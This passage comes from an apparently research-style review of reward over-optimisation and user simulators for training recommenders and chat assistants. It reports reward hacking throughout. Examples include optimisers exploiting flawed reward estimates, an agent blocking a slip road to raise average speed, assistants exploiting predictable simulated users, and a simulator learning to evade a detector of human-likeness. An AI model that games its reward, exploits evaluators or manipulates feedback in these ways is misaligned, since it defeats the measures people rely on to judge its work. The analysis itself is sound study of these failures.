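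| Reward used | 32 next states | 8 next states | 2 next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial system) | 1.50 | 1.98 | 2.92 |
| Oracle | 4.21 | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Inferred from optimal users | 2.45 (35%) | 4.04 (92%) | 3.86 (81%) |
| Inferred, 20% adversarial sessions | 2.52 (38%) | 3.94 (88%) | 3.83 (78%) |
| Inferred, 60% adversarial sessions | 1.92 (15%) | 3.41 (64%) | 3.71 (68%) |
| Inferred, 20% action noise | 2.40 (33%) | 4.06 (93%) | 3.90 (84%) |
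| Inferred, 60% action noise | 1.96 (17%) | 3.83 (83%) | 3.72 (69%) |

Li and colleagues report the oracle result with 32 next states as an improvement of "281%". That figure is the final value as a percentage of the initial one, so the increase is 181 per cent. They also say that all runs with 2 next states converge on the same value, but the final values in their table range from 3.71 to 4.08.

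Every setting improved on the initial system, even when most sessions came from users acting against their own interests. This may be because some of the gain does not depend on knowing what users want. In the initial system, an action scatters users over many states, about a quarter of which are rewarding. Once each action leads reliably to one state, an optimal user can choose among four known destinations. Even if the optimiser had picked those destinations at random, at least one would be rewarding 68 per cent of the time. Optimising against a random reward instead of the inferred one would show how much of the improvement comes from predictability alone, but Li and colleagues compare only with the initial system and the oracle. In addition, the adversarial rows show what an optimal user would get from the final system, which may differ greatly from what the adversarial users got.

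The number of possible sessions is not the only cause of the weak results with 32 next states. Li and colleagues noticed in 2019 that when the system has few constraints, each round of optimisation makes the sessions more alike. Most sessions end up passing through the same states, and the reward estimate gets worse each round. If the first estimate finds 5 of the 16 rewarding states, the optimiser sends users to those 5. The next log then contains few visits to the other 11, so more rounds add sessions but little evidence.

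### Neural networks and a penalty for change

In their second simulation, Li and colleagues used neural networks to represent the user, the system and the reward. Each state was a list of 50 numbers, and the user had 10 actions. They ran three rounds of 20,000 sessions on each of five randomly initialised systems, and inferred the reward by adversarial IRL. The penalty for moving away from the initial system was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the initial and optimised systems, multiplied by a weight of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.

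They replaced the true reward and the true user policy with estimates, one at a time. When the optimiser had both true versions, a weaker penalty gave a higher return, as expected, since limiting change can only hinder the optimisation of a correct reward. With the inferred reward, the system still improved, but its returns at the two weaker penalties were lower than with the true reward. At the strongest penalty, 0.1, they were not lower, perhaps because such a strong penalty disturbed the training. Finally, they also replaced the true user policy with the one adversarial IRL had recovered from the logs. The system improved in this version too, which is the closest to practice.

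In those runs the true reward was the average of the squares of the 50 numbers, so it grew as any of them moved away from zero. An estimate that captured only this trend would have stayed right however far the optimiser went, so the runs were an easy test for over-optimisation. When Li and colleagues used a network with random parameters as the true reward, optimising against inferred rewards produced smaller gains, and in some settings the return fell after the first round. They suggest that the initial systems behaved so randomly that the first logs contained little useful information, and point out that companies test real systems before release. But the optimiser had no means of detecting that its estimate was poor, and a company might not continue to a second round if the first made its system worse.

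Neither simulation tests what happens when the behavioural model is badly wrong. In the smaller one, uncorrupted users choose by much the same noisily rational rule that the inference assumes. The reward is defined as a weighted sum of features, with one feature for every state, so none is missing. In both simulations, users keep the same tastes and adapt fully to every new version. The corrupted logs depart from the model only through errors that Li and colleagues added at a set rate. Real users also differ from simulated ones in ways that an optimiser can exploit.

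### What the estimate leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies rewards that omit something users care about. In its example, the designer of a recommender values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designer can measure only advertising revenue and engagement quality, and optimises their sum.

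Suppose the service starts at 1 on each of the two measured attributes and 7 on each of the other two, and that no attribute can fall below 0. The measured sum is 2 and the total is 16. As the optimiser raises the measured attributes to 5 each, the other two fall to 5, and the total reaches its maximum of 20. If the optimiser continues, the measured attributes end at about 7.1 each and the others at 0. The measured sum has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1, but the total has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

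Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in a broad class of cases, optimising any incomplete reward for long enough pushes utility below any given level. The proof requires that moving far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when the attributes compete for limited resources and each has diminishing returns. It also requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, the omitted attribute could not fall below 0, which limited the loss. The theorem also matters less where attributes do not compete. For example, a search engine that fixes its spelling correction may improve things nobody measured.

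One proposed remedy is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the measured ones is a real gain. But a designer who could monitor well-being closely enough to hold it constant could probably have included it in the reward. Another is to optimise for a short time and then revise which attributes count. At the start of the example, an extra unit of revenue uses up a seventh as much of the shared limit as an extra unit of diversity, so the reward should favour revenue. When both are at 5, an extra unit of either uses up the same amount, and the designer should stop optimising. The proof that short steps help assumes that the optimiser never reduces an omitted attribute without gaining something measured in return. Without this assumption, the safest policy is to switch the optimiser off immediately.

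ISO also works in rounds, but it re-estimates only the weights on features that the designers chose at the start. If those features leave out well-being, more rounds will not add it, so someone has to check the system between rounds for anything that has got worse.

### Why the true reward turns down

Over-optimisation can happen even if the reward omits nothing. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a useful measure tends to become less useful once someone makes it a target.) The paper describes behaviour by how often it leads to each state and action. The expected return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by reward, so a reward gives a direction in which to move them. As long as the estimated direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one, the first moves increase the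 true return. Eventually some frequency reaches a limit, and the optimiser has to change direction to stay within it. The new direction may still raise the estimated return but lower the true one.

Suppose a long read is worth 1 to users and a picture gallery is worth −0.2, because galleries waste their time, but the designers have inferred 0.5 for galleries. A session has room for one long read and three galleries. The optimiser raises both at first, adding half a gallery for each long read. At the limit of one long read, the estimated value is 1.25 and the true value is 0.9. The optimiser can then add only galleries, and by the third, the estimate has doubled to 2.5 while the true value has dropped to 0.4.

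Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in grids, trees and random environments, making each estimated reward by mixing the true reward with an unrelated one. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not predict how often over-optimisation happens in search engines, but it shows that over-optimisation can happen without an elaborate loophole.

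They also derive a rule for stopping in time. The designers must supply an angle θ, the largest they believe possible between the estimated and true directions. They stop when

gain in estimated return ÷ change in frequencies < sin θ × size of the estimated reward.

In the gallery example, the size of the estimated reward is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12, so setting θ to the true angle of 38 degrees gives a threshold of 0.69. The estimate first rises by 1.12 per unit of change, which is above the threshold, so the optimiser continues. Once only galleries can increase, the estimate rises by 0.5 per unit, and the rule stops the optimiser at a true value of 0.9. If the designers had trusted their estimate more and set θ to 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.38, and the optimiser would have continued until the true value fell to 0.4.

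The rule prevented a fall in every experiment where the bound was correct, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to stop as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if most would still rise. It therefore suits systems where a fall would do serious harm. The angle θ is also hard to know. Skalse and Abate's results on slightly wrong discount factors mean that a flexible reward can fit the log perfectly and still be far from the true direction. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or another expensive measure of the true reward. In ISO, the guarantee would cover only the step in which the system changes and users do not.

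### Choosing the penalty

A penalty for moving away from the old system is a softer limit than a stopping rule. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how strong it should be. They start with a base policy, such as the current system, and the correlation r between the estimated and true rewards in the situations that policy leads to. They define reward hacking as optimising the estimate in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed correlates well with short journeys as long as cars drive normally. An optimiser that controlled a few of the cars used them to block the slip road, so motorway traffic moved fast but the cars stuck behind them never arrived.

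They prove that

gain in true reward / σ ≥ (1/r) × [gain in estimate / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and estimated rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new system has moved the frequencies of states and actions.

In the clickbait example, the base policy shows a random page, and the correlation r is 0.73. With four candidates, χ² is 1.29 and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.10, while the actual gain is 0.17. With ten candidates, the guaranteed gain is zero, so designers who knew only the correlation would have had reason to stop well before users were worse off than with random pages.

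The formula implies a penalty of √(1 − r²) standard deviations of the estimated reward, multiplied by the square root of χ². The weight √(1 − r²) is 0.44 when the correlation r is 0.9, and still 0.14 when r is 0.99. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, which gives a weight of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

The choice of what to penalise matters as much as the strength of the penalty. Developers of chat assistants usually apply a KL penalty to each response, and ISO's neural simulation likewise compares the old and new systems response by response. But small changes in each response can add up. Suppose a feed follows one gossip story with another 90 per cent of the time, and an update raises this to 95 per cent. The KL divergence per response is only 0.017, but the average run of gossip stories doubles from 10 to 20. Laidlaw and colleagues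 therefore penalise changes in how often people reach each state. They also prefer χ² to KL because it increases more sharply when the new system favours states that the old one rarely reached. A page that appears 1,000 times as often as before contributes 6.9 per visit to the KL divergence and 999 per visit to χ².

One study compared penalties in four realistic simulations, including one of insulin dosing in which the estimated reward gave too much weight to cost. Higher numbers are better.

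| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Estimate, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Estimate, KL on each action | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Estimate, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

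For a chat assistant that gives a single response, penalising actions and penalising states are equivalent, so only the choice between KL and χ² matters. In the insulin simulation, the penalty on each action did not improve on the base policy, while the χ² penalty on states and actions achieved most of what optimising the true reward did. Both results use the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Designers who can't observe user utility would have to choose the weight some other way, and would probably do less well. Measuring how often users reach each state also requires an additional network, which has to be retrained as the system changes.

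### Re-estimating the reward between rounds

Researchers first measured over-optimisation systematically in chat assistants. Gao and colleagues found in the early 2020s that the gap between estimated and true reward grew predictably with the amount of optimisation, and that larger reward models and more data made it less severe. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that the pattern has persisted across training methods and model sizes, and that retraining the reward model slows the process with diminishing returns. The cause can be as simple as a reward model accidentally learning to give apologies high scores, a case described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026). That paper proposes continually updating the reward model with information from inside the assistant as the assistant changes.

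Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the closest parallel to ISO's rounds. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons between a language model's answers, trained a reward model on them, and optimised the language model again. A much larger reward model stood in for human raters and supplied the true reward. In the first round, strong optimisation drove the true reward below zero. Later rounds avoided this collapse, but improvements flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

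Two of their choices made a large difference. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest. Restarting each round from the original language model was also safer than continuing from the previous round's model, because an over-optimised model rarely recovered. ISO instead infers the reward from fresh sessions and builds on the previous version of the system. Keeping old sessions would preserve evidence about pages that the new system no longer shows. The designers would have to record which version produced each session, or they would mistake each version's influence on users for the users' tastes. Old sessions also become misleading if tastes change, which Wolf and colleagues could not observe because they used fixed raters.

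Correcting a known error in an estimated reward may lead the optimiser to exploit a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer (2026) show that if developers stop a reward model from favouring long answers, for example, optimisation can shift to something correlated with length. They prove that no score computed on the old data can distinguish this shift from a successful correction, even if the developers know the true reward of everything in those data. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell the two apart. A search team that had corrected its reward for favouring clickbait would therefore need to check the pages the newly optimised engine shows for several faults at once.

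### Setting the limits in practice

The size of each step depends on how much the designers can check between steps. As in the example with pages A and B, many small steps can add up to a large mistake if the designers measure the penalty from the previous version. Measuring it from a version that users are known to be content with prevents this, but also blocks some real improvements. The designers can move that reference point forward when evidence from outside the user model shows that a newer version is better.

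Within a step, designers can make the estimate pessimistic by lowering each score in proportion to its uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model was trained on, so the method lowers its score. As n grew, ordinary best-of-n improved and then got worse, while the cautious version kept improving. In a search engine, the same approach would lower the ranking of pages that few users had visited. It would not correct errors about familiar pages, such as a high estimated reward for gossip that people read every evening and regret.

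The system can also choose among the high-scoring candidates at random, giving those with better scores a higher chance of selection. In a simulation where the estimate was wrong for only the top 5 per cent of answers, Khalaf and colleagues tuned the randomness and gained about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this method on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. The benefit was modest, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every type of error.

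Designers need some measurements of the true reward to set the randomness or the number of candidates. Khalaf and colleagues' method uses one sample of answers with both estimated and true scores to calculate how the true reward would change with more optimisation. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) similarly uses a limited number of true scores to set the weight of each of several models. With these methods, designers don't have to try every setting on users, but the sample must contain enough of the highest-scoring cases. In the clickbait example, a random sample of 100 pages would include about five pieces of clickbait. If the fault affected only one page in a thousand, the sample would probably miss it, but a strong optimiser would still find it.

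The designers don't have to find the exact peak. In the same example, comparing four candidates gives users 0.62, while comparing two gives them 0.57 and comparing eight gives them 0.56. Noticing a large overshoot is more important, and that takes data. To tell four candidates from ten reliably, the designers would need about 220 exact ratings of each version. On Kuaishou, where fewer than one view in 10,000 produces a survey answer, that would take more than two million views per version.

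## Testing and training on simulated users

Training an interactive system can take far more conversations than people can supply. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service assistant with 1,000 rounds of reinforcement learning, each with 8 attempts at each of 64 tasks, or about half a million conversations in total. They used simulated users, which are cheap and fast and spare people from dealing with half-trained assistants. Simulated users also make tests repeatable, because two versions of a system can be tested on the same user making the same request. A person who has just cancelled a flight with one version can't approach the next as if for the first time.

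In recommendation, early simulated users followed hand-written rules. Such a program might store a list of tastes and be more likely to click on items that matched them more closely. Other designers fitted simulators to logs to reproduce real users' clicks. ISO's user model is one of these, so it has the weaknesses of any inference from logs. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar development in dialogue, from rules and neural networks built for one domain to language models. Given a goal and a short description of a person, a language model can write the user's side of a conversation on almost any subject.

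A simulated user can write fluent messages without behaving as people do. Researchers call the difference between results with simulated users and results with people the sim-to-real gap, a term borrowed from robotics. How much harm the gap does depends on what the simulator is used for. Testing finished versions of a system requires the simulator to be accurate for those versions, while training a system on simulated users requires it to be accurate for any behaviour the optimiser might produce, including behaviour that no real user has ever encountered.

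### A comparison with 451 people

τ-bench is a public test of customer-service assistants. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and gives the assistant a database and the company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer, and at the end a program checks whether the database is in the expected state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put people in the customer's place. They recruited 451 participants, who played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran 31 simulators through the same tasks with the same assistant.

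To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, they average six scores into a User-Sim Index that runs from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover how users talk. For each habit, such as the share of messages that are polite, the score is

2 × the smaller value ÷ the sum of the two values × 100.

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages, compared with 15.3 per cent for people, which gives a score of 48. For task outcomes, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty and average the difference in the assistant's success rate across the bands. The last score compares answers to a survey taken after the conversation. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator overall.

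| Part of the index | What it covers | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | politeness, length, repetition, punctuation | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | how much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | doubt, certainty, questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | emotion, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | the assistant's success, by difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
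| Ratings | survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The column for people shows how well separate groups of participants matched one another, so it is a realistic upper limit. Communication style accounts for about two fifths of the difference between 92.7 and 76.0, while task outcomes account for very little. A designer who only wants to know how often an assistant succeeds may therefore find a simulator more useful than its index suggests. More capable models did not reliably make better simulators, except among OpenAI's GPT models.

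Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages as a simulated user had three words or fewer, compared with 29 per cent of people's. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave a name and postcode with no other words, later said they weren't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method in a single message, and finished in three turns.

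Simulators also push back less than people do. In an airline task, a person shown the wrong booking repeated that it was the wrong reservation. When GPT-4o played the same customer and the assistant pointed out that a booking was for a different trip, GPT-4o apologised and asked to add three bags to that booking anyway. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1 per cent of its messages, compared with 8.4 per cent for people.

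The simulators err in different directions. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6 per cent of messages, twice the rate of people (7.3 per cent), whereas UserLM-8B, a model trained on real users' messages, did so in 3.0 per cent.

People in this study were acting, but simulated users also reveal more at once than real users do. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones in logged chatbot conversations. Real users revealed 56 per cent of what they wanted in their first message, while two recent language models told to act as users, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, revealed between 70 and 77 per cent.

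### Success by whose judgement?

The assistant passed the automatic check in 63.6 per cent of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put the assistant in an "easy mode", because a customer who supplies every detail and never gets annoyed is much easier to serve.

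That is probably part of the explanation, but users straying from their instructions may be another part. All four simulators specially trained to act like users or like people gave the assistant a lower success rate than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. People can also stray from a script. If a participant accepts a different flight from the one in the instructions, the database ends in the wrong state even though the assistant did what the participant asked.

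The participants' judgements fit this explanation. They rated as successful 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the automatic check, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33 per cent of those that passed. They were therefore about as likely to consider a conversation successful when it failed the check as when it passed. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were also nearly the same in both groups.

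Customers can judge only what the assistant tells them, and it may report a change that it made incorrectly, so the check was not necessarily wrong 70.6 per cent of the time. The check tests the database itself, but against only one acceptable outcome. It also gives a single mark, whereas the survey distinguished fully completed tasks from requests that the assistant had rightly refused. A designer who used either measure alone as the reward would leave out something users care about.

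Ratings from a language model playing the customer were not a better measure. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, and its ratings of how human the assistant seemed were 1.11 points higher than people's, on a scale with only three levels. Its ratings for willingness to use the assistant again were 0.83 points higher, on a five-level scale. It was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the task had succeeded.

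### Asking the simulator to behave more like a person

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct these faults by describing them to the language model and telling it to avoid them. In a test on 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
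| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words that fall in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Average error in success rate | 0 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | not given | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and less hasty, as intended, but it also became too uncertain, and it showed less emotion although the instructions had asked for more. Overall, it resembled people less than before. Better instructions might still work, since this was only one trial on 50 tasks. But the trial shows that designers have to measure all of a simulator's behaviour after correcting part of it. Similarly, an optimiser can exploit a new fault in a reward after someone fixes an old one.

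The study has several limitations. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89 per cent gave English as their main language. The researchers used lists of words and phrases to identify emotion and accusations, and counted these in every message, whether or not the assistant had just made a mistake. A language model also screened the human conversations for poor role-play, and in a trial it rejected 6 of 40 conversations that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject curt or uncooperative people, the true gap is wider than the one reported. Zhou and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to other kinds of task. Designers of a feed or a search engine would need to compare clicks, rewordings and session lengths instead of messages.

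### A realistic average can still pick the wrong version

If a simulator added ten points to every version's success rate, a designer could still use it to choose between versions. It can mislead the designer when it favours some versions more than others. Suppose version A of an assistant asks for missing details and version B guesses them. A succeeds with 80 per cent of users who give all the details at once and 70 per cent of those who don't. B is quicker and succeeds with 85 per cent of the first group but only 40 per cent of the second. If 90 per cent of simulated users and 40 per cent of people give all the details at once, the overall success rates are as follows.

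| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 79% | 74% |
| Version B | 80.5% | 58% |

The simulator overstates A by only 5 points, so a designer who had compared it with people using A alone would have found it fairly accurate. Yet a designer who relied on it would choose B, which would fail many more people. Zhou and colleagues could not observe how often this happens, because every participant used the same assistant. When they repeated part of the work with a different assistant, the simulators ranked in much the same order of realism, but no people took part in that comparison.

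An average can also hide differences between groups of users. If an assistant succeeds with 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another equally large group, a simulator that gives 60 per cent looks perfectly calibrated but is wrong about both. The User-Sim Index would not reveal this, because it compares simulators with all participants together. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studies disparities between demographic groups on the retail tasks of τ-bench, and concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in such tests. Zhou and colleagues took their measure of task outcomes from that work, but did not report it by group. A team that serves several countries, or both novices and experts, would need a separate comparison for each group.

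### When an assistant learns to exploit the simulator

Training exposes an assistant to a simulator's peculiarities thousands of times, compared with once in a test, and reinforces whatever behaviour raises the reward. Simulator exploitation occurs when the assistant learns behaviour that works on the simulated user but not on other users. It is a form of over-optimisation in which the error is in the simulated user's responses, and it can happen even if the reward itself is correct.

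Zeng and colleagues tested for this by changing only how predictable the simulator was. Their method rewards an assistant for bringing a database closer to a required state, so the assistant can't earn reward just by sounding convincing. But it could still learn, for example, to phrase questions in a way that makes a particular language model give extra hints. They trained two assistants on users simulated by DeepSeek-V3.2, and varied the simulator's temperature, which controls how much its output varies. They set it to 0.1 for one assistant, so that the simulator replied in much the same way each time, and to 1.0 for the other.

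The assistant trained with the predictable simulator earned more reward in training and earned it sooner. When DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the user in the final test, this assistant's scores stayed high throughout. When GPT-4.1 played the user, the assistant's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The assistant trained with the more varied simulator earned less reward in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 as the user held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other assistant.

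Varying the simulated users can help. Suppose a clarifying question leads to success 70 per cent of the time with any user, simulated or real, while a particular phrase succeeds 95 per cent of the time with a predictable simulator by getting it to reveal everything. The optimiser will learn the phrase. If the phrase works only 60 per cent of the time on a more varied simulator, the optimiser will learn to ask the question instead. If the phrase works on only 20 per cent of real people, the question is the better choice for them too.

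The experiment clearly shows that training reward can be misleading, since it was highest for the assistant that ended up worse. But the evidence that the assistant lost competence comes from a second simulator, not from people, and Zeng and colleagues do not identify the behaviour that stopped working. Raising the temperature is also a limited remedy, because it only varies the replies of one model, and those replies may share traits such as politeness at every temperature. Zeng and colleagues suggest adding other models, different personalities, and users who interrupt or make mistakes.

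### What happened when the trained assistants met people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judge a simulator by how well an assistant trained on it serves people. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same method and the same two language models as judges, changing only the simulated user. All the simulators came from the same underlying model. The simplest was told to play a user with a given goal. Another began each conversation with a real user's opening message, and a third also received a personality, such as impatience. The fourth was trained further on users' messages in WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

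They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant chose a topic and saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side. At every turn, the participant picked the better reply and the conversation continued from it. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

| Comparison | Choices won by the assistant named first | 95% confidence interval |
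|---|---|---|
| Trained on the simplest role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
| Trained on the WildChat simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
| Trained on the WildChat simulator, against trained on the simplest role-player | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

Training the assistant on the simplest role-player had no detectable benefit for people. Its designers would not have guessed this from the training scores, because the assistant's score with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

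Testing the assistant on a different simulator would have helped, but not enough. With the WildChat simulator in the user's role, the same assistant scored 72.9, against 60.9 before training. That 12-point gain is smaller than 20 points but still large, and people noticed no improvement. One likely reason is that training and this test used the same judges, so the assistant may have learned to give answers those judges score highly. Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations with a checklist for each, with three other language models as judges. On that test, the assistant beat its untrained version only 55.4 per cent of the time. Designers who use a separate simulator for testing should therefore use a separate judge as well.

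More realistic role-play did help on WildBench. Assistants beat the untrained version 59.9 per cent of the time after training on the simulator with real opening messages, 61.3 per cent with added personalities, and 68.4 per cent with the simulator trained on WildChat. Basing the role-player with personalities on a newer and larger model made no significant difference, but enlarging the WildChat simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate to 75.0 per cent. A larger model can learn more about how people write when trained on their messages, whereas a more capable role-player may only become more fluent.

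WildBench probably favours the WildChat simulator somewhat, because both draw on the same population of users, though they share no conversations. The test with people does not have this bias, but it covered only writing. On WildBench, the WildChat simulator's advantage over the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing, and the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. People also never tried the assistants trained on the two better role-players. The result is therefore strong evidence against using the simplest and most common kind of simulator for open-ended tasks, and weaker evidence about its improved versions.

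### Training the simulator itself

Training simulators to learn from real users requires choosing what to reward. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* shows how easily this choice can go wrong. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to write the next line of everyday conversations. In one version, they rewarded it using a language model's score for how similar each line was to what the person had really said and whether it included all the same information. The scores rose throughout training, but the replies became long and over-obliging. Two annotators compared the model's lines with the real ones without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's 36.5 per cent of the time before training and never preferred them afterwards.

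The alternative was to reward the model for giving a high probability to the line the person actually said. Without reasoning, this raised the share of comparisons the model won to 47.25 per cent. Letting the model write out reasoning first, and rewarding reasoning that made the real line more probable, raised the share to 49.75 per cent. Reasoning had hurt results under the language-model judge because it helped the model score well with the judge. The human check used only 100 samples, so the difference between the two better methods could easily be due to chance.

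Matching the exact words of one reply may be too narrow an aim, since the person could have replied in many other ways. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore reward a simulator for being hard to distinguish from the real user. A language model takes the user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated, and rates on a seven-point scale which reply the user wrote. The reward stops rising at 5, because in early trials the simulator had learned to seem more human than the real users.

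They asked 360 participants to do the same task as the judge. A perfect simulator would win half the comparisons with real replies.

| Training | Chat | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for indistinguishability | 57% | 50% |

Wang and colleagues count the 57 per cent on chat as a success, and it is significantly higher than the other two figures. But participants in the chat test already could not tell the imitation-only simulator from the real user. A figure above 50 per cent means that people found the generated replies more convincing than the real ones, which does not show that the simulator was more accurate. On Reddit, where the results are easier to interpret, both rewards brought the simulator up to the level of real users. Participants were usually worse than a language model at spotting the real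 reply, so a Turing test with people can miss differences that a machine would find and an optimiser might exploit.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether a language-model judge can train a good simulator, but the two teams asked their judges different questions, and Wang and colleagues used a far larger judge. Wang and colleagues also report that rewarding the probability of the real reply worked less well than their own method. That comparison is not a fair test of Gandhi and colleagues' procedure, because it left out the part that trains the model directly on the real reply.

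A simulator can sound like a person and still be useless if it omits one of the user's requirements, because the assistant will then appear to have failed to meet a requirement it was never given. Gul and colleagues therefore reward both naturalness and coverage, the share of the user's requirements that the simulator mentions. They measure naturalness with a detector, a small model trained to tell real users from simulated ones. When they trained the detector only once, the simulator learned within 75 steps to evade it by writing fewer and much longer messages. They now retrain the detector every 25 steps, half on recent conversations and half on older ones, so that it learns to recognise new forms of evasion and can still recognise earlier ones.

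They call a conversation valid if it covers at least 80 per cent of the requirements, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as copying out the instructions, and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator, which Suh and colleagues trained on WildChat, and 6.7 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol playing the user. Real conversations were valid 80.2 per cent of the time. For tasks with seven requirements, UserLM-2.0's figure fell to 12.6 per cent, so most of its conversations on complicated tasks would still be unusable.

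Most of the improvement came from keeping to the task. The share of conversations that passed for human was already 68.2 per cent after imitation alone, and reward training raised it only to 71.8 per cent. On the strictest of the three measures, a detector trained to recognise one particular simulator, the average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4, against 96.4 for people. Reward training had evidently given the simulator new habits that a specialised detector could pick out. No one has yet reported whether those habits affect an assistant trained on the simulator.

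The simulators discussed so far produce only messages, so a designer needs a separate judge to decide whether the user is satisfied. Naous and colleagues train a simulator to write a private evaluation before each message. They do this because a user who finds an answer incomplete may just rephrase the question without complaining. The evaluation contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a few words of feedback, and it records whether the assistant followed the instruction and whether the user is about to praise or criticise. The logs did not record what users were thinking, so a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, guessed it from the conversations. It found neither praise nor criticism in 85 per cent of the labelled turns.

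Naous and colleagues checked the ratings against those people gave after 909 other conversations. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.40, depending on the size of the simulator, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-players of the same sizes. The ratings therefore contain some information about satisfaction, but not much. An assistant trained on them met 41.4 per cent of the requirements in WildBench's checklists, up from 28.8 per cent before training. One trained on a role-player's ratings met 40.5 per cent, so the gain from private evaluations is small. The clearer benefit is that training took less than half the computation, because it did not need a separate judge. A language model marked these results, and no people used the assistants. An assistant trained this way is also optimised directly for an inferred reward, and may learn to manipulate the feedback it receives.

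| Simulator | What it learns to do | Check with people | Effect on an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
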